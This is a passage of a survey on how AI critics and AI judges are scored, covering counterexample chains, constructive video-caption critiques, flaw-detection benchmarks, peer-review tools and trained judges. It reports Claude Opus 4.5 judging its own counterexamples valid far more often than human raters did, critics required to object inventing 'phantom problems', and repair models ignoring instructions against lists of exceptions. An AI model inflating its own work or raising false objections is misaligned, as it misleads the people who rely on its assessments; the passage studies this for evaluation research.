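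A counterexample counted as valid if it showed that the definition was too broad or too narrow. It was invalid if the definition already classified the scenario correctly, or if the scenario was confusing, unrealistic or beside the point. Five people (the two authors and three philosophy graduate students) rated 60 counterexamples from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of the Opus chains, and on average judged 32% of them valid. Opus 4.5, which had written these counterexamples, judged 60% of them valid. Of the 300 human ratings, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of those cases the person rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted.

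The human raters did not agree closely with each other either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of raters. It was 0.42 between Opus and the raters' majority verdict. Opus and the raters also tended to find the same counterexamples important, with a correlation of 0.59. This makes Opus more useful for comparing counterexamples than for counting how many are valid.

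Some cases were easy, and all five people and Opus agreed on them. One definition called a game an activity done for fun, and the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the match. They all accepted it because poker is still a game. They all rejected a counterexample to a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity. It described a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away, but two miles can count as close in the countryside.

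In another case, Opus accepted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a game that the definition wrongly left out, and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists in support. Four of the five people said that such make-believe isn't a game. The people also disagreed with each other about a definition of "accuse" as saying that someone did something wrong. The proposed counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted it, one thought the definition handled it correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous.

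Opus rated all the other counterexamples in the analysis, so Drucker and Mahowald treat the resulting validity rates as upper bounds on what people would accept. In the Opus chains, 69% of the first counterexamples were valid, but only 17% to 30% were valid in the second half of the chain. In the mixed-model chains, validity fell from 48% in the first round to 9% in the last. Over those 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its rated accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Access to the earlier rounds barely affected validity.

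Accuracy was still rising when validity began to fall, so part of the early drop probably came from better definitions, which left the critic fewer flaws to find. Improvement cannot explain why the models kept rewriting definitions for dozens more rounds with no gain in accuracy. The critic had to produce a counterexample in every round, whether or not it could find a real one.

Validity rates also depended on the concept. In the Opus chains, 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" were valid, compared with 12% for "mistake", and the differences between concepts were fairly consistent from chain to chain. Two critics' validity rates are therefore comparable only if both attacked the same positions.

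### Repairs to flaws that do not exist

The "neighbour" case shows how an invalid objection can make a definition longer without improving it. The definition already covers the rural family, but the repair model has instructions to revise it, so it might add that two miles counts as close in sparsely populated areas. The new definition would classify every case as before.

The make-believe case could do more damage. If most of the raters are right that make-believe without rules isn't a game, the definition was correct to exclude it, and a repair that includes it creates an error. A later critic may then find a valid counterexample to the new clause, and another repair may remove that clause. Some definitions did go back and forth. In the Opus chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just have knowledge, appeared or disappeared about four times per chain.

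Drucker and Mahowald suggest that such "phantom problems" may be one reason the definitions did not improve. Their experiment can't show how much these problems contributed, because no chain passed only valid counterexamples to the repair model. The repairs themselves were also poor. Even after a valid counterexample, the repair model often added a list of exceptions, despite instructions not to rely on this.

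The quality of the final definition is a bad score for the critic because it also depends on the repairs. There is also no human baseline, since philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods of work, but the study did not test how people would do over 50 quick rounds.

### The case for constructive criticism

The opposing view is that a critique must also explain how to fix the problem. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defends this view for detailed video captions. It holds that an effective critique must be accurate, complete and constructive, where "constructive" means explaining how to fix each error.

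Cen and colleagues argue in part that criticism without a remedy is often useless to the person who has to make the changes. In an OpenAI dataset, one answer says a cricketer was 25 when his career took off, and the whole critique is "The answer is incorrect." An editor who doesn't have the source cannot correct the age from this. Using ChatGPT with manual checks, they estimated that such critiques made up 47% and 49% of two parts of the OpenAI data, and 90% of the critiques in a dataset of questions about videos.

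Requiring critics to supply a fix can also make their objections more reliable. In the team's own process, a model drafts a caption, and a trained expert who has watched the video writes a critique with corrections. The model then rewrites the caption, and the expert edits the critique until the new caption is accurate. If the expert has invented or overlooked an error, the mistake is likely to show up in the rewritten caption, where a reviewer can catch it.

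These arguments are strongest when the critic already has the information needed for the fix. An expert who can see that a man in the video isn't wearing white can usually see that he is wearing black. The critics of Kempe's proof did not have a replacement for it, and a rule that required one would have excluded a valid objection. People who must choose between several policies have another reason to want an alternative, since all the options have drawbacks, but comparing policies is a different task from finding a flaw in one of them.

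Cen and colleagues tested their three properties by using language models to damage the experts' critiques in one way at a time. For the critique that a man is wearing black, not white, the inaccurate version has him wearing blue, and the non-constructive version keeps only the complaint that he is not wearing white. Other inaccurate critiques contain an extra false point, and incomplete ones lack one of the necessary corrections. They then compared models trained on the different sets of critiques.

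| Critiques used in training | Writing captions | Choosing the better caption | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert critiques after a second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Expert critiques before that check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| One correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| False points inserted | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
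| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

The caption and critique scores measure, from 0 to 100, how much the model's wording overlaps with the experts' text. Random guessing would choose the better caption 50% of the time.

All three kinds of damage lowered every score. False points did the most harm and missing fixes the least. A model trained on critiques with false points chose the better caption slightly less often than chance. Its captions scored 12.1, almost the same as the 12.0 from training on captions alone. In this task, accurate objections mattered more than suggested fixes, although removing the fixes still lowered the caption score by almost five points.

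This is only indirect evidence about revision, because the scores are for models trained on the critiques, not for captions rewritten with their help. The comparison also probably exaggerates the value of advice. The instructions for removing fixes turned any critique that consisted only of suggestions into a statement that the caption was accurate and needed no edits, so some flawed captions lost the objection along with the advice. The scores for writing critiques measure overlap with expert critiques that contain fixes, so a model that has learned to object without advising loses points even when its objections are right.

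### Which scores measure the objection alone

The non-constructive condition suggests testing any critique score by deleting the proposed fix, leaving the objection unchanged, and scoring the critique again. If the score measures only the objection, it should stay the same.

| Score | Effect of deleting the fix | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known flaw | none | whether the list of known flaws is complete |
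| Validity of a counterexample | none | how strict the judge is |
| LMCA centrality and strength | none | how the rater reads the position |
| Correct verdict | none | the reasons do not count at all |
| Overlap with an expert critique | lower if the expert gave fixes | wording |
| Quality of the revised text | usually lower | the skill of the reviser |

A suggested fix might count as dead weight on the LMCA rubric because it adds nothing to the objection. If a judge compares the critic's answer with the author's, the score mainly measures how good the critic's answer is, and the critic could win without identifying any flaw in the author's.

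Cen and colleagues also used a revision score, which mixes objection, advice and the reviser's skill. ChatGPT rewrites the caption using only the old caption and the critique, and the score compares the result with the expert's caption. If the critique states that the man is not wearing white, ChatGPT can delete the colour, but it can supply the right one only if the critique also mentions black. ChatGPT is also instructed to guess what a badly written critique means, so a good score may be partly due to its guess. Revision rewards mix the three in the same way.

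The size of a critic's lead can depend greatly on the score used. The model that Cen and colleagues trained scored 41.7 on overlap with the experts' critiques, compared with 3.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the revision score, the gap was smaller, at 15.9 to 7.5. Both scores count fixes as well as objections, so neither measures how many more real errors the trained model found.

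## Scoring critics against known flaws

One way to score a critic is to check its objections against an answer key of known flaws. Someone can plant the flaws in a text, or experts can list the ones they find in existing texts. The result is a count of flaws found and missed, whereas LMCA uses graded ratings.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

Recall is the share of known flaws that the critic finds. Precision is the share of its objections that are valid. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound texts that it objects to.

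| Critic | Flaws found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Objects selectively | 60 | 5 | 60% | 92% | 5% |
| Never objects | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

The critic that objects to everything has the highest recall, but its objections don't help identify which texts are flawed. Its precision is 50% only because half of the texts have flaws. In a collection of 100 flawed and 900 sound texts, its precision would be 10%. The selective critic would raise 45 false alarms alongside its 60 hits, so its precision would fall from 92% to 57%, even though its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same. Precision on an evenly split test set therefore overstates how far people can trust a critic on work that is mostly sound.

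The table also counts every objection to a flawed text as identifying the right flaw. If the critic that objects to everything identifies the right flaw in only 60 of the 100 flawed texts, its recall is 60% and its precision is 30%, because only 60 of its 200 objections are correct.

### What sound texts add to a test

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether models that recommend films, books and other products notice when a request rests on a faulty premise. In one example, a user asks for a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the data available to the model do not include font sizes. A model that misses the problem recommends a book anyway and makes up the font size.

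To build the test, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a request that could be answered with the available data. The same model then rewrote it to contain one flaw and kept the rest as similar as possible. Another model reviewed each pair, and people removed duplicates, which left 4,623 flawed requests. Eleven models answered them without any instruction to look for flaws. Three model judges decided whether each answer identified the flaw. Two graduate students scored 500 of the answers and agreed with the judges' combined result 83% of the time.

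For 400 of the requests, the models also answered the sound version. They objected to 49.45% of the flawed requests and 0.55% of the sound ones, or roughly 2,176 and 24 of the 4,400 answers to each version. Precision on these pairs was therefore about 99%. If only one request in 100 had a flaw, the same rates would give a precision of about 48%.

Without the sound requests, a detection rate of 49% would be hard to interpret, since a model that questioned half of all requests at random would score about the same. The flawed and sound versions of each request also concern the same user and products, so a model that objects only to the flawed one is probably reacting to the flaw rather than to an unusual topic or a long request.

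A low false-alarm rate is not enough either, because a model that never objects has a rate of zero. These models had been asked for recommendations, so their default was to go along with the request. In the Counterexample Game, the critic had to object in every round, and most of its later counterexamples were invalid. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the instructions probably explain part of the gap. A false-alarm rate measured when models are free to help the user is therefore weak evidence of their rate when they are told to find faults.

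Detection also varied by type of flaw. On the full test, the models detected 77% of requests that the data could not support, 67% of requests that went beyond what the system could or should do, and 63% of contradictory requests, but only 10% of requests that left out information needed to choose a recommendation. Some of these last misses may be harmless, since a shop assistant may reasonably answer a vague request with a suggestion before asking questions. Chen and colleagues present the test as a diagnostic tool and warn that it doesn't estimate how often real users make such requests.

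The sound half of a test set needs checking too. If a supposedly sound text has an unnoticed flaw, a critic that points it out will be marked as raising a false alarm. The risk is small for a short request that an evaluator can compare with a page of data, but serious for a research paper.

### Calling a solution wrong and naming the error

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) scored critics' verdicts and reasons separately, because a correct verdict can rest on the wrong reasons. The dataset contains long solutions to questions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or described its errors. Some of the errors were genuine mistakes by models, including all of those in the answers to medical exam questions. Experts wrote the flawed science solutions on purpose, and models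 wrote the flawed mathematics solutions.

Each tested model had to judge whether a solution was correct and describe any errors. A Claude model then compared this description with the expert's. In science and mathematics, the tested model had to find the first error in the solution. The table shows the best model's result on each task for some of the datasets.

| Material | Verdict (F1) | Naming the error | Comparison for naming the error |
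|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 80% | 34%, one clinician |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79%, o3 with the correct solution supplied |
| Theorem-based mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | 91%, o3 with the correct solution supplied |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60%, human experts |
| Such arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | not applicable | 40% | 26%, human experts |
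| Surgery answers, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85%, majority of three clinicians |

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here, though, precision and recall measure how well the model recognises *correct* solutions, so a model that accepts everything can get a respectable score. It would get 0.67 on the science solutions, half of which are correct, 0.81 on the surgery sentences, most of which are correct, and only 0.44 on the medical exam answers, most of which are flawed. The two scores of 0.94 therefore reflect quite different levels of skill.

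On the science solutions, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was clearly worse at naming the errors. A test that recorded only verdicts would not have shown this difference. The gap between the two columns doesn't show how often a model was right for the wrong reason, because F1 and accuracy are different measures.

The hardest items were arguments that classified a program correctly but misidentified what was wrong with it, like the failed objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument. The model had to explain the mistake in the argument, and even the best model did so only 40% of the time. Recchia and colleagues inspected the failures and found that both models and human annotators often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right verdict. A critic can infer from a wrong verdict that there is an error to look for, but these arguments gave no such hint.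 Human experts scored 26%, which suggests that the task was partly ambiguous, so the 40% is hard to interpret as a measure of ability alone.

The science dataset also contains ambiguity. When o3 could see the correct solution next to the flawed one, its description matched the first error the expert identified only 79% of the time. The remaining cases may include both mistakes by o3 and disagreements about which step first goes wrong. Either way, the best score without the correct solution, 69%, looks better compared with 79% than with 100%.

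Some tests give critics credit for locating a flaw, which is easier to check but is weaker evidence that the critic understood it. The flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was in his treatment of five-sided regions. A critic who rejected that step because "no map contains a five-sided region" would find the right location for a false reason. Comparing the critic's description of the flaw with a reference description avoids this problem, but a grader must then decide whether the two refer to the same flaw. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their model grader may favour certain ways of describing an error.

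### Critical questions and incomplete answer keys

Researchers can collect questions that would expose the weak points of an argument in a public debate, even though nobody can list all its flaws. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* for 220 contributions to real debates about subjects such as politics and airline policy. They produced about 22 questions for each text, some from templates for common types of argument and others with a language model. If an argument relies on an expert, for example, the templates include questions about whether that person is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree.

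Journalists and fact-checkers then gave each question one of three labels:

- **Useful:** the answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text.
- **Unhelpful:** the question is legitimate but unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
- **Invalid:** the question can't challenge any of the arguments.

An annotator who chose "invalid" had to give one of five reasons: the question's reasoning is wrong, it is unrelated to the text, it introduces concepts that aren't in the text, it is so general that it would fit any text, or it doesn't criticise anything, like a reading-comprehension question. Of the 4,976 questions, 61% were useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 in the last trial round, which is moderate agreement.

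In one text, a speaker says that money did not flow into industry in the developed world because that form of capitalism was not generating a large enough surplus. Asking whether anything else could explain where the money went is useful. Asking how the speaker defines "the developed world" is unhelpful, and asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid. A question can be useful even if the speaker has a good answer to it, so the standard is lower than for a valid objection. The share of useful questions therefore can't be compared directly with the share of valid objections in other tests.

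*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used this dataset. Thirteen teams submitted systems that wrote three questions for each of 34 texts, and each system's score was the percentage of its questions labelled useful. A program compared each question with the reference questions for that text and copied the label of the closest one. If none was close enough, the question got no credit in the automatic score, but the organisers later labelled it by hand.

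This second step changed the winner. A team called COGNAC led the automatic ranking with 61.8, ahead of ELLIS Alicante with 50.0. After the manual check, ELLIS Alicante had 67.6 and COGNAC 62.7. Each team had submitted 102 questions, so the answer key had missed about 18 useful questions from ELLIS Alicante and only one from COGNAC. An incomplete key can thus favour critics whose objections resemble those the evaluators have already collected. (The winning system used GPT-4o to write eight questions per text and GPT-4o again to choose the best three.)

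Models did much worse when asked to label the questions directly, without the key. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that no model they tried this way, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), agreed with the human labels at a kappa above 0.1. When Claude instead matched new questions to the reference questions, its agreement with a person doing the same task was 0.57, but it found no match for about 35% of the questions. Some of the unmatched questions were useful, though most were not.

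### Finding real errors in scientific papers

Papers are long and specialised, so a complete list of their errors is even harder to produce. The SPOT test in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) includes only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. It contains 91 such errors from 83 papers in ten fields. The authors corrected 59 of them, and the other 32 led to retractions. The most common types were mistakes in equations or proofs (37) and duplicated images (27).

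Each model had to list every error it could find in a paper, with its location. An objection counted as a hit only if it gave the right location and another model confirmed that it described the known error. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Over repeated runs, the models rarely found the same errors again. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once.

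These figures imply that o3 found about 19 of the errors in a single run and made roughly 300 other objections, between three and four per paper. Son and colleagues counted all the other objections as false. If one more of o3's objections to each paper had been right, its precision would have been about a third. They consider this unlikely because experts examined the objections of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to a few withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science, and found only one correct objection outside the key, about a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. With so few papers examined, the exact precision is uncertain, but it was probably low.

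The invalid objections could look plausible. One mathematics paper was withdrawn because of a gap in the proofs of two theorems, but both models objected only to a section that the gap did not affect. In a materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid, but one was the concentration before mixing and the other was the concentration in the final mixture, so both could be right.

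These results are from early 2025, and models have since improved. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reused 26 of the papers, which contain 29 errors in equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science. A single call to a model found more than half of them. Comparing this with o3's overall recall exaggerates the progress, because o3 was already much better at finding this type of error than others. With four attempts, it found 63% of errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. The later test also checked only whether each report contained the known error, so it measured recall and not precision.

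### Planted errors in papers

Planting errors in papers gives a larger test set than collecting errors that authors have admitted. AAAI, a large AI research conference, added an AI-written review to the human ones for all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 main track. To test the system, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues had a model insert errors into papers from the previous year's conference, which gave 783 altered copies with one error each (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

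The full system caught 64% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for a review. The system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check calculations, searched the web for related work, and then criticised and revised its own review. It did best on technical correctness, where it caught 76% of the errors, and worst on claims about the significance of the work, where it caught 45%. The significance stage had caught 53%, but some of these errors were missing from the final review. Recall can therefore depend on whether the evaluator scores the critic's working notes or only its final review.

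*ProReviewer* (2026) reports much lower rates on 115 other papers, each with one error in a finding, result or conclusion. Its own system caught 27% of the errors and the best alternative 21%. The models, papers and errors all differ from those in the AAAI test, so the lower figure doesn't show that the system is a worse critic.

The mix of errors in a test can greatly change a critic's overall recall. Given its recall for each type, the AAAI system would find 48% of the errors in a test where 90% concerned significance and 10% correctness, and 73% if the proportions were reversed. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) found that models were best at spotting weaknesses in the analysis of results and worst at spotting those in the literature review. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 errors planted in ten papers, suggests weighting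 each type by how often it occurs in a random sample of real papers, but nobody yet knows these frequencies.

Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones of the same type. If someone changes one sentence of a finished paper, other sentences may contradict it, whereas an author who makes a mistake early may write the rest of the paper to fit it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) adds that a model may plant the kinds of errors that models find noticeable. A critic's recall on planted errors could then overstate its recall on the errors that matter to human experts.

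### False alarms in reviews of papers

Planting an error in a paper lets evaluators test whether a critic finds it, but not whether the critic's other objections are valid. An objection to an unaltered passage may be mistaken or may identify an error that was already in the paper, and only an expert who checks the passage can tell which.

The AAAI organisers surveyed authors and reviewers, receiving 5,834 responses, but did not have experts check the objections in this way. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. They also rated the AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points). Participation was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI system, so these ratings are weak evidence about how many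 objections were valid.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a panel examined the objections that AI reviewers raised to unaltered copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The paper defines the false-positive rate as the share of objections that are clearly false, which is closer to 1 minus precision than to the false-alarm rate defined above, because the denominator is objections rather than sound texts. The rate was below 9% for most systems in astrophysics and below 10% for six of the nine in machine learning. Ambiguous objections did not count as false, so the real share may be somewhat higher.

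Most of these systems thus had over 90% of their objections pass the check, compared with 6% for o3 on SPOT. Better models may explain part of this difference, but the scoring also contributes. SPOT rejected every objection missing from its answer key, while the panel rejected only those it judged clearly false.

Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. For the leading systems, the panel judged 30% of these objections false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general comments. Half of all the false objections were about mathematics. The critics made these errors even though mathematics may be easier to check than most subjects.

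General comments also affect precision. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the machine-learning papers with a more structured prompt, it made 69 objections instead of 131, and 9 of them were false instead of 12. The share of false objections still rose from 9% to 13%, because the structured prompt had mainly removed general comments, which are rarely wrong. A critic could therefore improve its precision by adding general comments, even if they told authors very little.

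## Scoring critiques with model judges

Nobody can list every flaw in a philosophical argument, so the main alternative to an answer key is to have someone rate each critique. Experts sometimes take more than half an hour to rate one critique, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, a release note for an early version of LMCA. A training run can easily produce 10,000 critiques, and one person would need about 1,700 hours to rate them at ten minutes each. A model judge is much faster, but its ratings are useful only if they resemble the experts'. Researchers check this by having the judge rate critiques that experts have already rated.

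### Two measures of a judge's error

Cooper and colleagues used two measures in their 2025 paper. The first, the weighted pairwise ranking error, depends only on the order in which a judge puts critiques of the same position. Take two critiques that an expert scored *r*₁ and *r*₂, with *r*₁ higher. The loss for this pair is

- 0 if the judge also scores the first critique higher,
- (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / 2 if the judge scores them equally,
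- *r*₁ − *r*₂ if the judge scores the second critique higher.

The error is the average loss over all pairs for a position, averaged again over positions. Suppose an expert scores three critiques 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. The judge has reversed only the last two, which the expert scored 0.2 apart, so its error is 0.2 / 3, or about 0.07. If it had reversed only the first two, which the expert scored 0.5 apart, the error would have been about 0.17. Weighting by the gap makes sense because a narrow expert preference matters less and is more likely to be noise.

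A judge that guesses at random should have an error of half the average gap between critiques. On LMCA, random ratings had an error of 0.173, which implies an average gap of about 0.35. GPT-5 had the lowest error in 2025, at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. GPT-4o's error was 0.146, and GPT-4.1 nano did no better than chance. The 95% confidence intervals were around ±0.02, so the order of models with similar errors is uncertain. On the small test set that several people rated, the human raters' first scores had errors of 0.007 to 0.024 against the group's final average. GPT-5's error was 0.068, with an uncertainty as large as the error itself.

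Letting the models reason at length before answering made little difference. It lowered the error of Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. Putting worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some mistakes.

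The second measure, the custom weighted loss, compares the scores themselves. If Δ is the difference between the expert's score and the judge's, the loss for one critique is

0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

If the expert's clarity score is below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, weighted equally, because an expert who can't follow a text can't reliably rate its other qualities.

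Claude Opus 4's rating of the failed Aunt Dahlia objection shows how this works. Opus 4 and Emery Cooper, the main human rater, both gave the objection 1 for centrality, clarity and single issue, and 0 for dead weight. Cooper gave it 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 1 and 0.9. The loss is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73

This was one of the model's largest mistakes. Its average loss over the dataset was 0.242.

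The ranking error might not have reflected this mistake at all. Cooper gave the successful objection an overall score of 1. If Opus 4 had given it 0.95, the two objections would have been in the right order and the loss on the pair would have been zero, even though Opus 4 rated a worthless objection as excellent. A score of 0.85 would have produced the maximum loss of 1.

The two measures can also rank judges differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ranking error than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.118 against 0.143), but a higher custom loss (0.375 against 0.318). It was better at telling which critique was stronger, but its scores were further from Cooper's. Ranking error is enough for a developer who only wants to pick the best of several critiques. Testing whether a critic can write a very strong critique also requires accurate absolute scores, because a lenient judge may give a 0.9 to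 a weaker one.

### Timid ratings and the switch to a correlation

A more familiar measure is the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between two sets of ratings. Cooper and colleagues advise against using it naively, because an inaccurate judge can improve its score by moving all its ratings towards the middle. In their example, the expert ratings are all 0 or 1, and the judge picks the right side 80% of the time. If the judge gives ratings of 0 and 1, its mean squared error is 0.2. If it gives 0.17 and 0.83 instead, the error is

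0.8 × 0.17² + 0.2 × 0.83² ≈ 0.16

Moving the judge's ratings closer to 0.5 can improve its score even though it still ranks the critiques in the same order and is no better at assessing them. The improvement is larger for less accurate judges. A judge with 60% accuracy would do best with ratings of 0.4 and 0.6, and one that is only guessing should rate every critique 0.5.

An unsure judge ought to give unsure ratings, but such ratings make the results hard to interpret. In 2025, only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on the overall score than a rule that gave every critique the dataset's average score of a little over 0.3. Most of the same models ordered critiques better than chance, so they had some skill that the squared error did not show.

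The custom loss uses absolute differences, which have a related problem. A judge that rates every critique 0.3, regardless of content, will do better than one that rates every critique 0.6, only because 0.3 is closer to the typical score. Cooper and colleagues suggest that comparing models may require first rescaling each model's ratings to the human distribution.

The 2026 leaderboard avoids both problems by reporting a Pearson correlation, as Epoch AI explains. If *x* is the judge's overall score for a critique, *y* is the experts' average, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the means over all critiques, the correlation is

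Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

Adding 0.2 to all of a judge's ratings, or halving each rating's distance from the mean, does not change the correlation. If half of the expert ratings in the earlier example are 0 and half are 1, the judge has a correlation of 0.6 whether it answers with 0 and 1 or with 0.17 and 0.83. The correlation is undefined if a judge gives every critique the same score. Unlike the ranking error, the correlation can use positions that have only one rated critique.

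If the noise in the expert scores is unrelated to a critique's true quality, the estimated ceiling of 0.85 implies that roughly 28% of the variation in those scores is noise. Under that assumption, perfect ratings would correlate with the noisy scores at the square root of the share of variation that isn't noise, and 0.85² is about 0.72. Cooper and colleagues loosely extrapolate that models will start to reach the ceiling around August 2027.

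A high correlation doesn't show that a judge is strict enough. A judge could rate every critique 0.3 too high, or accept far too many objections, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the Counterexample Game, and still correlate well with the experts. The correlation also compares critiques of different positions, so a judge could raise it by recognising which positions tend to have weak critiques. This would not lower its ranking error.

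### Grading a critique that no expert has rated

To score a critic, the judge has to rate new critiques. If a position already has three critiques rated by experts, Cooper and colleagues ask one model to write a fourth. They then give a second model the rubric and the three earlier critiques with their ratings, and ask it to rate the new one.

The examples help because they show how the experts read the position. If they include an expert's score for the objection that forced ethnic mixing overrides people's choices, for instance, the judge can score a similar objection consistently. They help less when the new critique raises a different point, because they then show only how strict the raters are in general. The dataset averages 2.6 critiques per position, and in 2025 many positions had only one critique or only bad ones, so some judges will have no example of a good critique of the position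 in question.

The only published claim about this method's accuracy is that it produces "fairly accurate ratings". Cooper and colleagues do not give an error rate, name the judge or describe how they checked the ratings. One check would be to hide a rated critique, have the judge grade it using the others as examples, and compare its grade with the expert's. This would test the judge only on critiques already in the dataset, and a new model may write critiques whose errors are harder to spot than those in the rated ones. Expert ratings of a sample of the new model's critiques would be better evidence.

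*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* describes how, by 2025, the team had spent a lot of effort on prompts that made models rate critiques as the experts did. The team had just begun work on prompts for writing critiques, and the model judges and the dataset were already speeding up that work.

Independent evidence also suggests that examples help judges. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. The reference ranking came from a formal scheme that gives each argument the same starting score, then raises it for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attacking one, with stronger arguments counting for more. The models received the arguments as a list and had to work out which supported or attacked which.

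On 19 short debates, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the reference when the prompt gave only a simple instruction. Adding three worked examples from other debates raised this to 0.29, and adding an instruction to reason step by step raised it to 0.32. Using both raised it to 0.46. The models did worse on longer debates. In two acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men* with 39 and 33 arguments, the best average correlations were 0.33 and 0.28, compared with 0.43 in an act with 11. Sanayei and colleagues also found biases related to the length and position of arguments, which the better prompts reduced.

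These models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores. The reference ranking is also a poor substitute for expert judgement of a single critique. Every argument starts with the same score, so a foolish argument keeps that score if nobody answers it, while a good one loses points when others criticize it. The results are more useful as a sign that how well a model judges can depend heavily on its prompt.

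### A judge trained on expert ratings

In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described an attempt to train a judge on LMCA ratings instead of relying on prompting alone. Most judges write out their reasoning before giving a score, and training a judge to imitate this would require good written reasoning for each critique. LMCA includes few comments with its scores, and writing an explanation would take experts much longer than giving a rating. The researchers therefore trained a judge that gives only the rating.

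They used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and asked it for a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they could read the probabilities of all ten digits at once and take the weighted average. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, its rating is

0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

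which they convert to the scale from 0 to 1. The model gives the same rating every time, whereas a judge that writes out its reasoning can reach a different score on each attempt, and researchers have to average several.

The training target was also a set of probabilities. Instead of treating the expert's digit as the only right answer, the researchers used a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the expert's rating. If μ is that rating on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve, the target probability of digit *k* is proportional to

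exp(−(*k* − μ)² / 2σ²)

For example, with a rating of 6 and a width of 1, the target probabilities are about 40% for 6, 24% each for 5 and 7, 5% each for 4 and 8, and almost nothing for the rest. Training moves the model's probabilities towards these by minimising the cross-entropy, which is large when the model assigns low probability to digits with high target probabilities.

This target penalises near misses less than large errors, which suits uncertain ratings. It also stops the model from producing a middling rating by splitting its probability evenly between the lowest and highest digits, neither of which describes a middling critique. Training on the average alone would have allowed this.

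Asking for a digit without any reasoning cost Qwen little accuracy. Before training, its ranking error was 0.108 with a bare digit and 0.100 when it reasoned first and the researchers averaged three attempts. For Claude Opus 4.8, the difference was somewhat larger, at 0.065 against 0.050. (Anthropic does not provide the model's probabilities, so the researchers estimated its immediate rating from eight short answers.)

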